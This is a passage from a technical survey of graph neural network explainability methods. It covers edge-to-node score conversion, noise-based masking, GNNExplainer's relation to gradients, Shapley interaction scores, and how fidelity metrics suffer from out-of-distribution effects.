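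| SubgraphX | How much does this connected group add, averaged over which other nodes are present? | Features set to zero when scoring |
| SeeExplainer | Which clusters and edges have more effect than an average edge? | Clusters or edges taken out whole |
| CF-GNNExplainer | What is the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the label? | Edges deleted, degrees recomputed |

### From edge scores to node scores

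Several of these methods score edges, so finding influential nodes requires converting edge scores into node scores. One option is to add up the scores of a node's edges, but this favours hubs. A node with ten edges that score 0.1 each gets a total of 1.0 and outranks a node whose only edge scores 0.9. Taking either the mean or the maximum gives these nodes 0.1 and 0.9 instead, but the mean penalises a hub that has one vital edge and many unimportant ones.

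Adding edge scores to get node scores also ignores the direction of the edges. In the one-layer voting network, occlusion gives the three red edges $+1$ each, the blue edge $-1$ and the grey edges 0. If each edge's score is added to the nodes at both ends, each red neighbour gets 1 and the target gets 2. The target therefore ranks first, even though its own colour is not used in the calculation.

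In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Llorente, Fawzy and colleagues (2023) give an edge's PGExplainer score to the node that sends the message. They argue that if the edge matters, the information coming from that node must matter. This is right for the one-layer voting network, but in a deeper GNN the sender may only be relaying information from other nodes, as the hub does in the two-layer version. The score is then a reasonable measure of the hub's importance as a relay, but a reader could easily conclude that the hub's own features mattered.

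For GNNExplainer, Llorente and colleagues avoid converting edge scores to node scores by learning a mask over nodes instead of edges. They use the mask values from before the sigmoid, because the sigmoid would squeeze many high scores together near 1 and make them hard to rank. Converting node scores to edge scores causes problems too. To compare PGExplainer with a gradient method that scored nodes, Luo and colleagues gave each edge the average score of its two ends. An unimportant edge between two important nodes then scores highly, so a poor result for the gradient method may partly reflect the conversion.

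Llorente and colleagues also found that many explainers failed to identify important neighbours in GNNs without self-loops. The two-layer voting network, which has no self-loops, shows one possible reason. The target's direct neighbours pass information on but are not sources of it, so an explainer that scores sources will miss them in a test that deletes nodes.

### Noise in place of deletion

A mask removes information by shrinking messages, and the shrinking may itself affect the prediction. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call this effect scale drift. They measure the scale of a layer by the average squared length of its messages. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total and has a mask weight of $\rho_e$, they show that masking reduces the scale to at most

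$$1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

of its original value. With four equal messages, masking one completely leaves 75% of the scale.

The limit holds exactly in the first layer, but it can fail in later layers if messages cancel. For example, masking the blue edge in the voting network raises the target's total from 2 to 3, so the messages the target sends in the next layer grow. But in the GNNs that Luo, Yin and colleagues trained, masks consistently shrank the messages, and the gap tended to persist or widen from layer to layer. This happened even when the mask kept exactly the edges marked as the right explanation, so poor explanations can't be the only cause.

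Their alternative replaces part of each message $m_e$ with noise of the same length:

$$\tilde m_e = \sqrt{\rho_e}\; m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\;\epsilon_e$$

The noise $\epsilon_e$ points in a random direction. The message is intact at $\rho_e = 1$ and all noise at $\rho_e = 0$. Its average squared length is the same for every value of $\rho_e$.

The scale of the combined messages can still change. The average of four identical messages of length 1 has a squared length of 1, but four independent noise messages partly cancel, so the expected squared length of their average is only 1/4. The method therefore reduces scale drift without removing it. This fits the measurements, in which message sizes stayed much closer to the originals than with masking but did not always equal them.

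On Rings-Count, a molecular benchmark, the researchers kept the edges marked as the right explanation and either masked the rest or corrupted them with noise. Masking weakened the original prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, and noise by only 0.02. When they kept random edges instead, noise still weakened it by only 0.04. On a second benchmark, Rings-Max, masking weakened the prediction less when they kept the right edges than when they kept random ones (0.36 against 0.48), while noise had about the same effect in both cases (0.14 and 0.13). So noise disturbs the model less than masking does, but in this test it was also worse at distinguishing a good explanation from a random one.

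NICE, the full explainer, adds two steps. It first learns how much of each message to restore, balancing the loss in predicted probability against the total amount restored. It then applies a version of Integrated Gradients along the path from pure noise to that partial restoration, and uses the result as the edge scores. On each of eight molecular benchmarks, it ranked the marked edges better than nine other methods did, with the largest lead on Rings-Max. The extra steps evidently recover a useful signal, although agreement with marked edges tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

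### Explaining one layer at a time

Most perturbation methods compare only the final outputs. In *SliceGX*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also examine earlier layers. They cut the GNN off after a chosen layer and attach the original classifier to the representations at that point. They then look for a connected subgraph that is sufficient or necessary for both the shortened model's prediction and the full model's.

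SliceGX separates explanatory nodes from connectors, which lie on the paths between the explanatory nodes and the target. This resembles the distinction between sources and routes. It chooses the explanatory nodes with a score that combines two quantities:

$$f = \gamma\, I + (1-\gamma)\, D$$

$I$ is the share of nodes that the chosen set influences strongly, measured with the Jacobian, and $D$ is the share whose representations differ enough from those in the set. Neither depends on the predicted label. SliceGX uses the label only afterwards, when it checks whether the subgraph is sufficient or necessary and swaps nodes if it is neither. Whether a node appears in the explanation may therefore depend more on the graph's edges than on the prediction.

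Yu and colleagues compared SliceGX with six other explainers on three-layer GCNs, using 100 target nodes from each of six datasets. SliceGX had the best fidelity on all six. On BA-Shapes, the house-motif dataset, removing its explanation lowered the predicted probability by 0.69, compared with 0.47 for the next best method. It was also 6 to 55 times faster than its competitors. But its explanations were large, which makes high fidelity easier to achieve. Yu and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the graph's nodes to be explanatory, which is 35 nodes in BA-Shapes, where each house has only five.

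Yu and colleagues' most distinctive result is a diagnosis of why a GCN labelled a fraudulent review benign in a network of product reviews. The shortened models gave the correct label after one and two layers, and the error appeared at the third. By comparing the explanations for layers two and three, they traced the error to node 306, a benign review three steps from the misclassified review. They suggested retraining the third layer or using only two layers.

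The diagnosis is plausible, since a third layer brings in nodes three steps away. However, the classifier was trained on representations from the third layer, and SliceGX also applies it to those from the first and second. A change of label between layers could mean that the new information caused the error, or that the classifier handled the earlier representations poorly and was right by chance. Deleting node 306 and rerunning the full model would test the diagnosis more directly.

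## When gradients and masks agree, and the evidence both can miss

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, while an edge gradient is a slope computed in one backward pass. He, Mishne, Rafiey and Wang show that in simple networks the search mostly recovers the signs of the gradients. If both methods pick the same edge, GNNExplainer's mask may therefore add little independent evidence to what the gradient already showed. Both methods can also miss the same evidence.

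### The one-layer case

In a linear network with one layer, each neighbour $u$ adds a fixed amount $c_u$ to the output, its weight times its feature. If the edge from $u$ has mask weight $\omega_u$, the masked output is $s = \sum_u \omega_u c_u$. Leaving out the penalties, GNNExplainer's loss for the label "red" is $-\log \sigma(s)$, and its slope with respect to one mask weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \omega_u}\big[-\log \sigma(s)\big] = -\big(1 - \sigma(s)\big)\, c_u$$

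The factor $1 - \sigma(s)$ is positive and the same for every edge, so the direction a weight moves depends only on the sign of $c_u$. Gradient descent raises the weights of the three red edges in the voting network towards 1 and lowers the blue edge's weight towards 0. The grey edges' weights stay near their starting value of about 0.5 until the size penalty pushes them to 0.

He and Mishne prove the corresponding result for mutual information: the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with a positive contribution. (Certainty about the wrong label is not a risk here. If the full output is positive, the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, so no choice of edges can make the model as certain of the opposite label.)

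A large size penalty changes the result because a red edge's weight stops growing once $1 - \sigma(s)$ falls to the penalty. With the penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example, this happens when the red weights total about 2.2, so that mask had room for only two of the three red edges. With a penalty of 0.001, all three weights reach 1.

In this network, the edge gradient, occlusion, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give a score of $c_u$. GNNExplainer keeps only the sign of $c_u$, so a neighbour that contributes 10 and one that contributes 0.1 can both end up with a weight of 1. He and Mishne suggest that this insensitivity to size may be why plain gradients beat GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

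### Edges whose gradient changes sign

In a deeper network, a message can cross the same edge in more than one layer, so the output need not be linear in that edge's weight. The result then requires the output's slope with respect to that weight to keep the same sign between 1 and 0, with all other mask weights fixed. If the slope is positive throughout, the best weight is 1, and if it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0.

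A small example shows what happens otherwise. In the two-layer voting network, let the target $v$ be red, with two neighbours $a$ and $u$. Node $a$ has no other neighbours, while $u$ has one more, which is blue. If one mask weight $\omega$ covers both directions of the edge between $v$ and $u$, the output is

$$f(\omega) = 1 + \omega^2 - \omega$$

The 1 comes from the target's own red vote travelling to $a$ and back. The same vote also travels to $u$ and back, crossing the masked edge twice, which gives $\omega^2$. The blue vote crosses that edge once and gives $-\omega$.

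The slope is $2\omega - 1$. At the intact graph this is $+1$, so the gradient counts the edge as support for red. Occlusion gives the edge a score of 0, because the output is 1 with or without it. A mask without penalties moves towards 1 if it starts above 0.5 and towards 0 if it starts below. GNNExplainer's weights start at random values that average 0.5, so the direction depends on the random start. The entropy penalty doesn't change the direction, because its slope is zero at 0.5 and elsewhere it pushes a weight further from 0.5.

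The disagreement between gradients and occlusion disappears if each edge gets a separate weight in each layer. Every walk crosses exactly one edge per layer, so the output of a linear network is linear in the weights of any single layer. The score of the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$C^{(\ell)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell-1)}} \cdot h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

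An edge's score in a layer is both the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's weight in that layer and the change in output when the edge is removed from that layer. In the example, the edge from $v$ to $u$ scores $+1$ in the first layer, and the edge from $u$ to $v$ scores 0 in the second because the red and blue votes it carries cancel.

The scores within one layer add up to the output, and removing several edges from that layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. This doesn't hold for edges in different layers. Removing both of the edges just described leaves the output at 1, although their scores total $+1$. With ReLUs, the equivalence holds only on average, and only if every ReLU is active independently with the same probability, an assumption much like the one behind the random-walk result.

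### How closely trained networks follow the theory

He and Mishne compared GNNExplainer with a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement with cosine similarity, which treats two masks as lists of numbers and equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

For the red-blue task, a one-layer linear network was trained on four graphs, and its predictions were explained on a fifth. The entropy penalty was off, the size penalty was 0.001, and the rule ignored gradients below 0.001. The average similarity was 0.998, about as close as the theory predicts.

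On the infection task, where a four-layer network with ReLUs predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.847. This is weak evidence about where a fully trained mask would end up. The red-blue test used a learning rate of 0.5 so that the mask would converge, but the infection test used 0.003 for 100 steps. If the explainer uses the common Adam optimiser, whose steps are roughly the size of the learning rate, a mask weight that starts at 0.5 probably ends between 0.43 and 0.57. A mask this flat can still be similar to the rule. For example, if 72% of the edges have positive gradients, a mask that gives every edge the same weight has a similarity of 0.85.

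The layerwise result did better. In the same infection network, gradients and occlusion gave very similar scores in every layer, despite the ReLUs.

They also checked how often the sign condition holds on real data, using three architectures with one to five layers on eight datasets. For each prediction, they lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign. In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, with slightly more in more nonlinear networks. In graph classification, almost all of them did. One reason may be that the graph classifiers used layer normalisation, which rescales the representations and can turn a helpful change into a harmful one. (A few had also learned nothing useful: the attention networks with four and five layers were at chance on sentiment.)

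GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive-gradient rule on the graph datasets. He and Mishne think GNNExplainer's penalties may cause this by pushing weights towards 0 or 1, but their theorem doesn't cover these cases. They also note that the theorem treats edges one at a time, while GNNExplainer adjusts them all together. Some other explainers are even closer to older ones. For example, EiG-Search, which ranks edges before searching for a subgraph, normally gives a single edge exactly its occlusion score.

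### Negative evidence

In the voting network, GNNExplainer gives the blue edge a final weight of 0, the same as the grey edges, although only the blue neighbour counts against red. A bank using the same kind of mask couldn't tell a counterparty that made an account look safer from one that had no effect on the model's output.

The derivation also suggests a remedy, which is to rerun GNNExplainer with "blue" as the target label. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(-s)$ and every slope changes sign, so the new mask keeps the blue edge and drops the red ones. Subtracting it from the original mask gives $+1$ for red, $-1$ for blue and 0 for grey, which are the exact contributions. In He and Mishne's red-blue test, the difference between the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw edge gradients. The remedy is mostly useful to someone who already relies on GNNExplainer, because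 it needs two rounds of optimisation while the gradients need only one backward pass.

With more than two classes, no label is the single opposite of red, and a blue edge can have no effect on the score for red. Explaining the score for red minus the score for blue restores the $-1$, but evidence for green then needs a separate comparison.

### Two nodes that back each other up, and two that need each other

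Gradients and occlusion have another blind spot, which changing the target label doesn't fix. Suppose an output depends on two nodes, $a$ and $b$, each of which is present (1) or absent (0). In one model either node is enough (OR), and in another both have to be present (AND):

$$f_{\mathrm{OR}} = 1 - (1-a)(1-b), \qquad f_{\mathrm{AND}} = ab$$

Both nodes are present, and the baseline has neither, so the output rises from 0 to 1 in both models. For OR, the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 0$, and removing $a$ leaves the output at 1. For AND, the slope is $b = 1$, and removing $a$ lowers the output to 0. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes while both nodes grow from 0 to 1 together:

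$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{2} \ \text{ for OR}, \qquad \int_0^1 t\,dt = \frac{1}{2} \ \text{ for AND}$$

Shapley values average each node's credit over every order in which the nodes can be added. For OR, the first node added gets all the credit, and for AND the second does, so each node again averages 1/2.

| Model | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
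| OR | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average, $(a+b)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Nodes $a$ and $b$ always get the same score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish the three models. Gradients and occlusion give OR and AND different scores, but a 0 could also mean that a node is irrelevant, and a 1 that it contributes independently of the other, as in the model $a + b$. A single score per node therefore can't show whether either node is enough on its own or both are required.

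The last two columns must match. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) uses the classical identity that a Shapley value equals an integral of slopes along the same diagonal path, taken through a version of the model that is linear in each node's presence separately. The OR and AND formulas already have that form, so the two methods agree on them.

Methods that select a subgraph can omit relevant nodes, and different methods do so in opposite cases. With a size penalty, GNNExplainer keeps only one of the OR nodes, because the other adds nothing once the first is fully present. A search for the smallest deletion that changes the prediction returns both OR nodes but only one of the AND nodes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves more generally, for edges, that an explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps every minimal subgraph that is sufficient by itself. In the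 OR model, $a$ and $b$ are each sufficient alone, so neither alone can be necessary.

This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks. *Zorro* found explanations that had no part in common, although each was enough for the same prediction, and interpreted them as duplicated flows of information. Information can also be redundant in the data but not in the model. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) warns that a model may learn to rely on only one of two equally useful sources. A score of 0 for the unused source is then faithful, even though a retrained model might use that source instead.

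Splitting credit also makes Shapley values a poor guide to which nodes to keep. Suppose any one of four interchangeable nodes adds 1 to the output, the other three then add nothing, and a fifth node adds 0.3. Each interchangeable node has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the fifth node ranks first. But keeping only the fifth node preserves 0.3 of the total output of 1.3, while keeping only one of the others preserves 1. Papillon and Miolane choose compact explanations by repeatedly removing whichever part affects the output least at that point. In this example, their procedure removes three of the interchangeable nodes and then the fifth, which leaves the best single node to keep, though it doesn't guarantee the best choice in general.

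### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction scores address the problem by giving pairs of nodes their own numbers. Let $\nu(T)$ be the model's output when only the nodes in $T$ keep their features. The joint effect of nodes $i$ and $j$, beyond what each adds separately, is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = \nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

For OR this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for AND it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. A negative value indicates redundancy and a positive one synergy. For the average it is 0. With more than two nodes, the Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect over all sets $T$ of the other nodes:

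$$\phi(i,j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|T|}}\; \Delta_{ij}(T)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ nodes.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, compute these scores for GNNs with a method called GraphSHAP-IQ. It first splits the output into Möbius terms, one for each set of nodes:

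$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \nu(T)$$

Each term is the part of the output that needs all the nodes in $S$ together. AND has a single term of $1$ for the pair. OR has a term of $1$ for each node and a term of $-1$ for the pair, which corrects for counting the same evidence twice. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) explains that the Shapley value divides each term equally among the nodes in it, and a node's value is the sum of its shares. Each node therefore gets $1/2$ under AND and $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ under OR, so dividing the terms hides the difference between the two functions.

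A graph with 30 nodes has about a billion sets, but most of their terms are zero. GraphSHAP-IQ uses this as follows:

1. It lists every set of nodes that fits inside at least one node's receptive field.
2. It runs the GNN once for each of these sets, giving all other nodes the graph's average features.
3. It computes the Möbius term for each set.
4. It combines the terms into Shapley values and interaction scores, up to whatever group size the user chooses.

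The term for a combination of nodes is exactly zero if no single node's receptive field contains the whole combination, the readout is a sum or mean, and the output layer is linear. This is because each node's representation depends only on the nodes in its receptive field, and a linear readout only adds the representations up. For one molecule of 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs of the model to compute the other terms.

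The GNN had correctly labelled that molecule mutagenic. The largest scores were for interactions along the bonds of its nitro groups, not for the nitrogen atoms, so a ranking of single atoms would have missed them. For a network trained to recognise benzene, the largest positive Möbius term in a 21-atom molecule was for the ring's six carbon atoms together, as hoped, since a benzene ring needs all six.

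Suppose a toxic group occurs twice in a molecule, too far apart for any node's receptive field to include parts of both. With a linear readout, the two groups contribute separately to the class score, so their interaction is zero. Either group alone can still bring the predicted probability close to 1, making the other redundant, but GraphSHAP-IQ explains the score before it is converted to a probability. With a nonlinear readout, Muschalik and colleagues found interactions beyond the receptive fields, and the shortcut no longer gives exact results.

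Hubs are a problem too, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the largest receptive field. Even in a one-layer network, a hub with 62 neighbours has 63 nodes in its field, which means at least $2^{63}$ runs. GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the size of the groups it considers, but the scores are then approximate.

Heidari and Rabusseau avoid the restriction on the readout. They train a small substitute model to imitate the GNN's output for different sets of nodes, then compute the scores from the substitute. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with exact Shapley values and about 0.96 with exact pair scores. For groups of three, the similarity was only 0.48 until they chose the training sets more carefully, which raised it to 0.91.

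In the main timing test, on 20 small molecules, a single explanation took 198 seconds with the substitute, compared with 11.6 for GraphSHAP-IQ. The substitute was faster in most cases only after about 50 requests for the same molecule, and a user could avoid repeating the computation by saving GraphSHAP-IQ's results after the first request. The substitute's main advantage is that it works with models that GraphSHAP-IQ can't handle exactly.

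Pair scores can also hide what a model does. Take a majority vote among three nodes, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. If the third node is absent, the other two must both be present, so their joint effect is $+1$. If the third is present, either of the other two is enough, and their joint effect is $-1$. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0 for every pair, and each node's Shapley value is 1/3. A plain average of the three nodes gets the same scores. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out that scores of this kind measure synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel.

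The Möbius term for all three nodes, $-2$, does reveal the difference. So does another index, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), which divides that term among the pairs, giving each pair 1/3 and each single node 0. Two reasonable indices therefore disagree about the same vote, with one attributing it entirely to individual nodes and the other entirely to pairs. Including larger groups removes the ambiguity but soon produces too many numbers to read, since 30 atoms form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

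Another option is to use separate terms for AND and OR, as in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023). The OR model then needs one term instead of three, which is much closer to how a person would describe it. But AND terms alone can already reproduce any output, so the split between AND and OR terms isn't unique. It depends on an added rule, such as preferring the fewest terms.

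## Testing explanations without knowing the right answer

When two explainers pick different nodes for the same prediction, both can be right, as in the OR model, or one can be wrong. For most real predictions nobody knows which nodes the model used, so researchers can't compare the explanations with a known answer. Instead, they change the graph, rerun the model and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies.

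### Fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus

Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on the whole graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation, a set of nodes or edges. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = p(G) - p(S)$$

where $G \setminus S$ is the graph without the explanation and $p(S)$ is the probability when the model sees only the explanation. Researchers average both over many graphs. A high fidelity-plus suggests that the explanation is necessary, and a fidelity-minus near zero suggests that it is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also gives a combined score, the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$, which is low if either part is poor.

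In the one-layer voting network, the target has three red neighbours, one blue and two grey. The network outputs 2, which corresponds to a 0.88 probability of red.

| Explanation | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ |
|---|---|---|
| One red neighbour | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two red | 0.38 | 0 |
| Three red | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| Three red and two grey | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| All six neighbours | 0.38 | 0 |

The value of −0.07 is negative because the model is more confident when it is given only the red neighbours than when it is also given the blue one. Many papers take absolute values, which turns this into an error of 0.07 and makes two red neighbours look more sufficient than three.

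Fidelity-plus can also be negative. If the explanation is the blue neighbour alone, removing it raises the probability of red, so fidelity-plus is −0.07. The blue neighbour is important as evidence against the prediction, but *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) interprets a negative value as a sign that the explainer failed to find important nodes.

The names of the fidelity tests aren't standard. *QGShap* (2025) uses "fidelity-plus" for the test that keeps the explanation and "fidelity-minus" for the test that removes it. Sun, Li and Dong (2025) use the same names in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* and add that a lower fidelity-minus is better. But by their formula, a low value means that removing the explanation hardly changed the prediction.

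### Why size has to be held fixed

Large explanations can score well on fidelity more easily than small ones. Keeping the whole graph leaves the prediction unchanged, so its fidelity-minus is always 0, and removing it usually destroys the prediction. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) consider this limitation inherent in fidelity, including the improved version they propose in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*.

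The usual solution is to compare explanations of equal size. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each explanation and average the results. But some explainers give most edges a score of zero, so the order of those edges is arbitrary. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, therefore compare explainers at a size small enough for every method to fill with non-zero scores, between 10% and 30% of the edges in their datasets.

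When explanations differ in size, fidelity-plus can't penalise those padded with irrelevant nodes. In the table, adding the two grey neighbours to the three red ones leaves the score unchanged. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for irrelevant edges when a test deletes the whole explanation, or deletes each of its edges with a fixed probability. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges, chosen at random from the explanation. With one deletion in the voting network, the average drop is 0.15 for the three red neighbours alone and 0.09 with the two grey ones added, because two in five deletions now hit a grey node.

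One test used a self-explaining GNN, a model that selects a subgraph and predicts from it. As the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, necessity measured by random deletion at a fixed rate rose only from 18 to 21 on a scale of 100. With a fixed number of deletions, it fell from 54 to 34.

### The out-of-distribution objection

The main objection to fidelity is that deleting parts of a graph produces graphs unlike any the model was trained on. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a molecule whose mutagenicity is explained by a nitro group, which has only two bonds. To compute fidelity-minus, the evaluator gives those two bonds to a model trained on whole molecules. If the prediction changes, the nitro group may not be sufficient for the original prediction, or the model may handle such a small fragment badly.

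Amara and colleagues found signs of this in a trained network. The network's representations of fragments from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it labelled the fragments non-toxic. They also tested three artificial explainers on datasets with marked answers: "Truth" returns the marked edges, "Inverse" returns all the others, and "Random" scores edges at random. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, Inverse got the best score for sufficiency. This counts less against the sufficiency score than it seems to, because Inverse was scored on everything it selected, which is most of the graph.

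The better evidence comes from removing edges in Inverse's order, unmarked edges first. If those edges carry no information, removing them should not change accuracy. But accuracy fell, both on mutagenic molecules and on artificial graphs containing houses or grids. The drop disappeared when Amara and colleagues trained the model further on the reduced graphs, so at least part of it had occurred because the model was unfamiliar with such graphs.

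The way an evaluator assembles a subgraph can also affect the test result. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, compared two ways of turning the same edge scores into a subgraph. Taking the highest-scoring edges often produces disconnected pieces, while the original graphs are usually connected. Their alternative starts with the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that touches the subgraph so far. This nearly doubled the model's accuracy on GNNExplainer's subgraphs for most subgraph sizes.

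Explainers face the same problem while they search, because a graph with fractional edge weights is already out of distribution for the original model (*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) trains a generator to produce more realistic graphs for the explainer to use.

### Deleting only a little

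Zheng and colleagues' reply is to change the graph less. Their robust fidelity deletes a random 10% of the explanation's edges to test necessity, and a random 10% of the other edges to test sufficiency. With $E_\alpha$ standing for a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = p(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = p(G) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

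with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives back the ordinary versions.

The measures were tested on explanations of known quality, made by removing some edges from the marked motif and adding others. Each measure's ranking of these explanations was then compared with the number of edits separating each one from the motif. A good fidelity-plus measure should fall as the edits increase, so the ideal rank correlation is −1.

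| Dataset | GCN, ordinary $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

(GIN, the graph isomorphism network, adds up messages without dividing by degree.)

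The improvement is large, but the test is easier than it looks. Zheng and colleagues held the share of added edges constant within each correlation, so only the share of missing motif edges varied. An explanation with more motif edges loses more of them to random deletion, which lowers the prediction further as long as those edges matter to the model. The test doesn't show whether robust fidelity detects added edges, and Azzolin and colleagues' proof implies that the necessity version of the metric can't.

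The failure on Tree-Grid is also ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly there. If the trained GIN didn't rely on the grids, an accurate measure would disagree with the marked answer.

Small deletions can underrate an explanation when nodes or edges are redundant. Suppose either of two edges is enough for a prediction, and the explanation correctly contains both. Ordinary fidelity-plus is 1, because deleting both edges destroys the prediction. Robust fidelity has only a 1% chance of deleting both in each draw, so its expected value is 0.01. With 50 draws, the number Zheng and colleagues used, there is about a 60% chance that the test never deletes both edges and scores the explanation 0.

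### Training the model on the damaged graphs

GInX-Eval takes the opposite approach and makes the damaged graphs familiar:

1. It ranks the edges of every training and test graph with the explainer.
2. It removes a fraction $t$ of them, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. It trains the model further on the reduced training graphs.
4. It records one minus the accuracy on the reduced test graphs as the score.

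A high score means the removed edges carried information the model couldn't recover from the rest. Amara and colleagues ran this test on six datasets and found that occlusion, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer did no better than randomly chosen edges. GNNExplainer was competitive with the marked answer.

However, random edges did about as well as the explanation marked as correct on every dataset that had one, except Benzene. On those datasets, failing to beat random edges is therefore weak evidence against an explainer. The networks also stayed fairly accurate after losing many edges. On the mutagenic molecules, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random.

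A deeper problem is that the retrained model can learn to use other evidence, as it could when Hu and colleagues retrained their model without one feature. If a molecule contains two toxic groups and the original model used only one, an explanation that correctly identifies that group can get a low score because the new model can rely on the other. GInX-Eval therefore measures how much information the edges hold for a model of this kind, which is useful for checking a dataset's marked answers but differs from faithfulness to the original model. Amara and colleagues offer it as a validation tool rather than a routine metric, mainly because of the training it requires.

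### Replacing the rest of the graph

An evaluator can also keep the graph's size and edges and replace only the contents of the nodes outside the explanation. *Zorro* introduced a measure of this kind called RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a message can be lost before the receiver misreads it. It is the probability that the prediction survives when random values replace every feature outside the explanation:

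$$F(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(X) = f(X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M))\}\big]$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for features in the explanation and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ holds the random values.

One argument for using random values is that even an empty explanation can pass the test when zeros are used. In an example from the *Zorro* paper, a model predicts class 1 if four nodes' features add up to zero or more. Setting every feature to zero makes the sum zero, so the model still predicts class 1 even though the explanation is empty.

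In the voting network, if each replaced neighbour is equally likely to be red, blue or grey, the prediction stays "red" 60% of the time when one red neighbour is kept, 81% with two and 96% with three. When the other neighbours were deleted instead, one red neighbour was enough to keep the label. In this example, replacement gives a finer scale and allows for the other neighbours voting differently.

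Rathee and colleagues use the same measure and draw the random values from the dataset, which they say keeps the altered inputs in distribution. That is true of each value separately but not of the combination, since drawing atoms independently can put an oxygen where a carbon had four bonds. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* shuffles features within the same graph and averages over ten shuffles, which preserves the mix of elements but can still misplace them. Both methods leave the edges unchanged, so they can't test whether a model relied on the graph's shape.

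Azzolin and colleagues also replace edges by attaching the explanation to the remainder of another graph from the dataset. The combined graph may look odd where the two parts join, but most of it comes from real graphs. The extension sufficiency test, developed for self-explaining GNNs, also evaluates an explanation by surrounding it with other parts of the graph.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. Small deletions stay close to real graphs but barely test redundant evidence, further training tests a different model from the one being explained, and replacement depends on a good source of realistic substitutes. For a molecule, I expect swapping the remainder to be the most informative test if a chemist can rule out impossible hybrids.

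### When the explainer and the evaluator remove edges differently

An evaluator who uses deletion can either remove an edge from the graph or only block its message, and the two methods can give different outputs. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that the same choice arises when explainers compute their scores, because they also switch edges off in the process.

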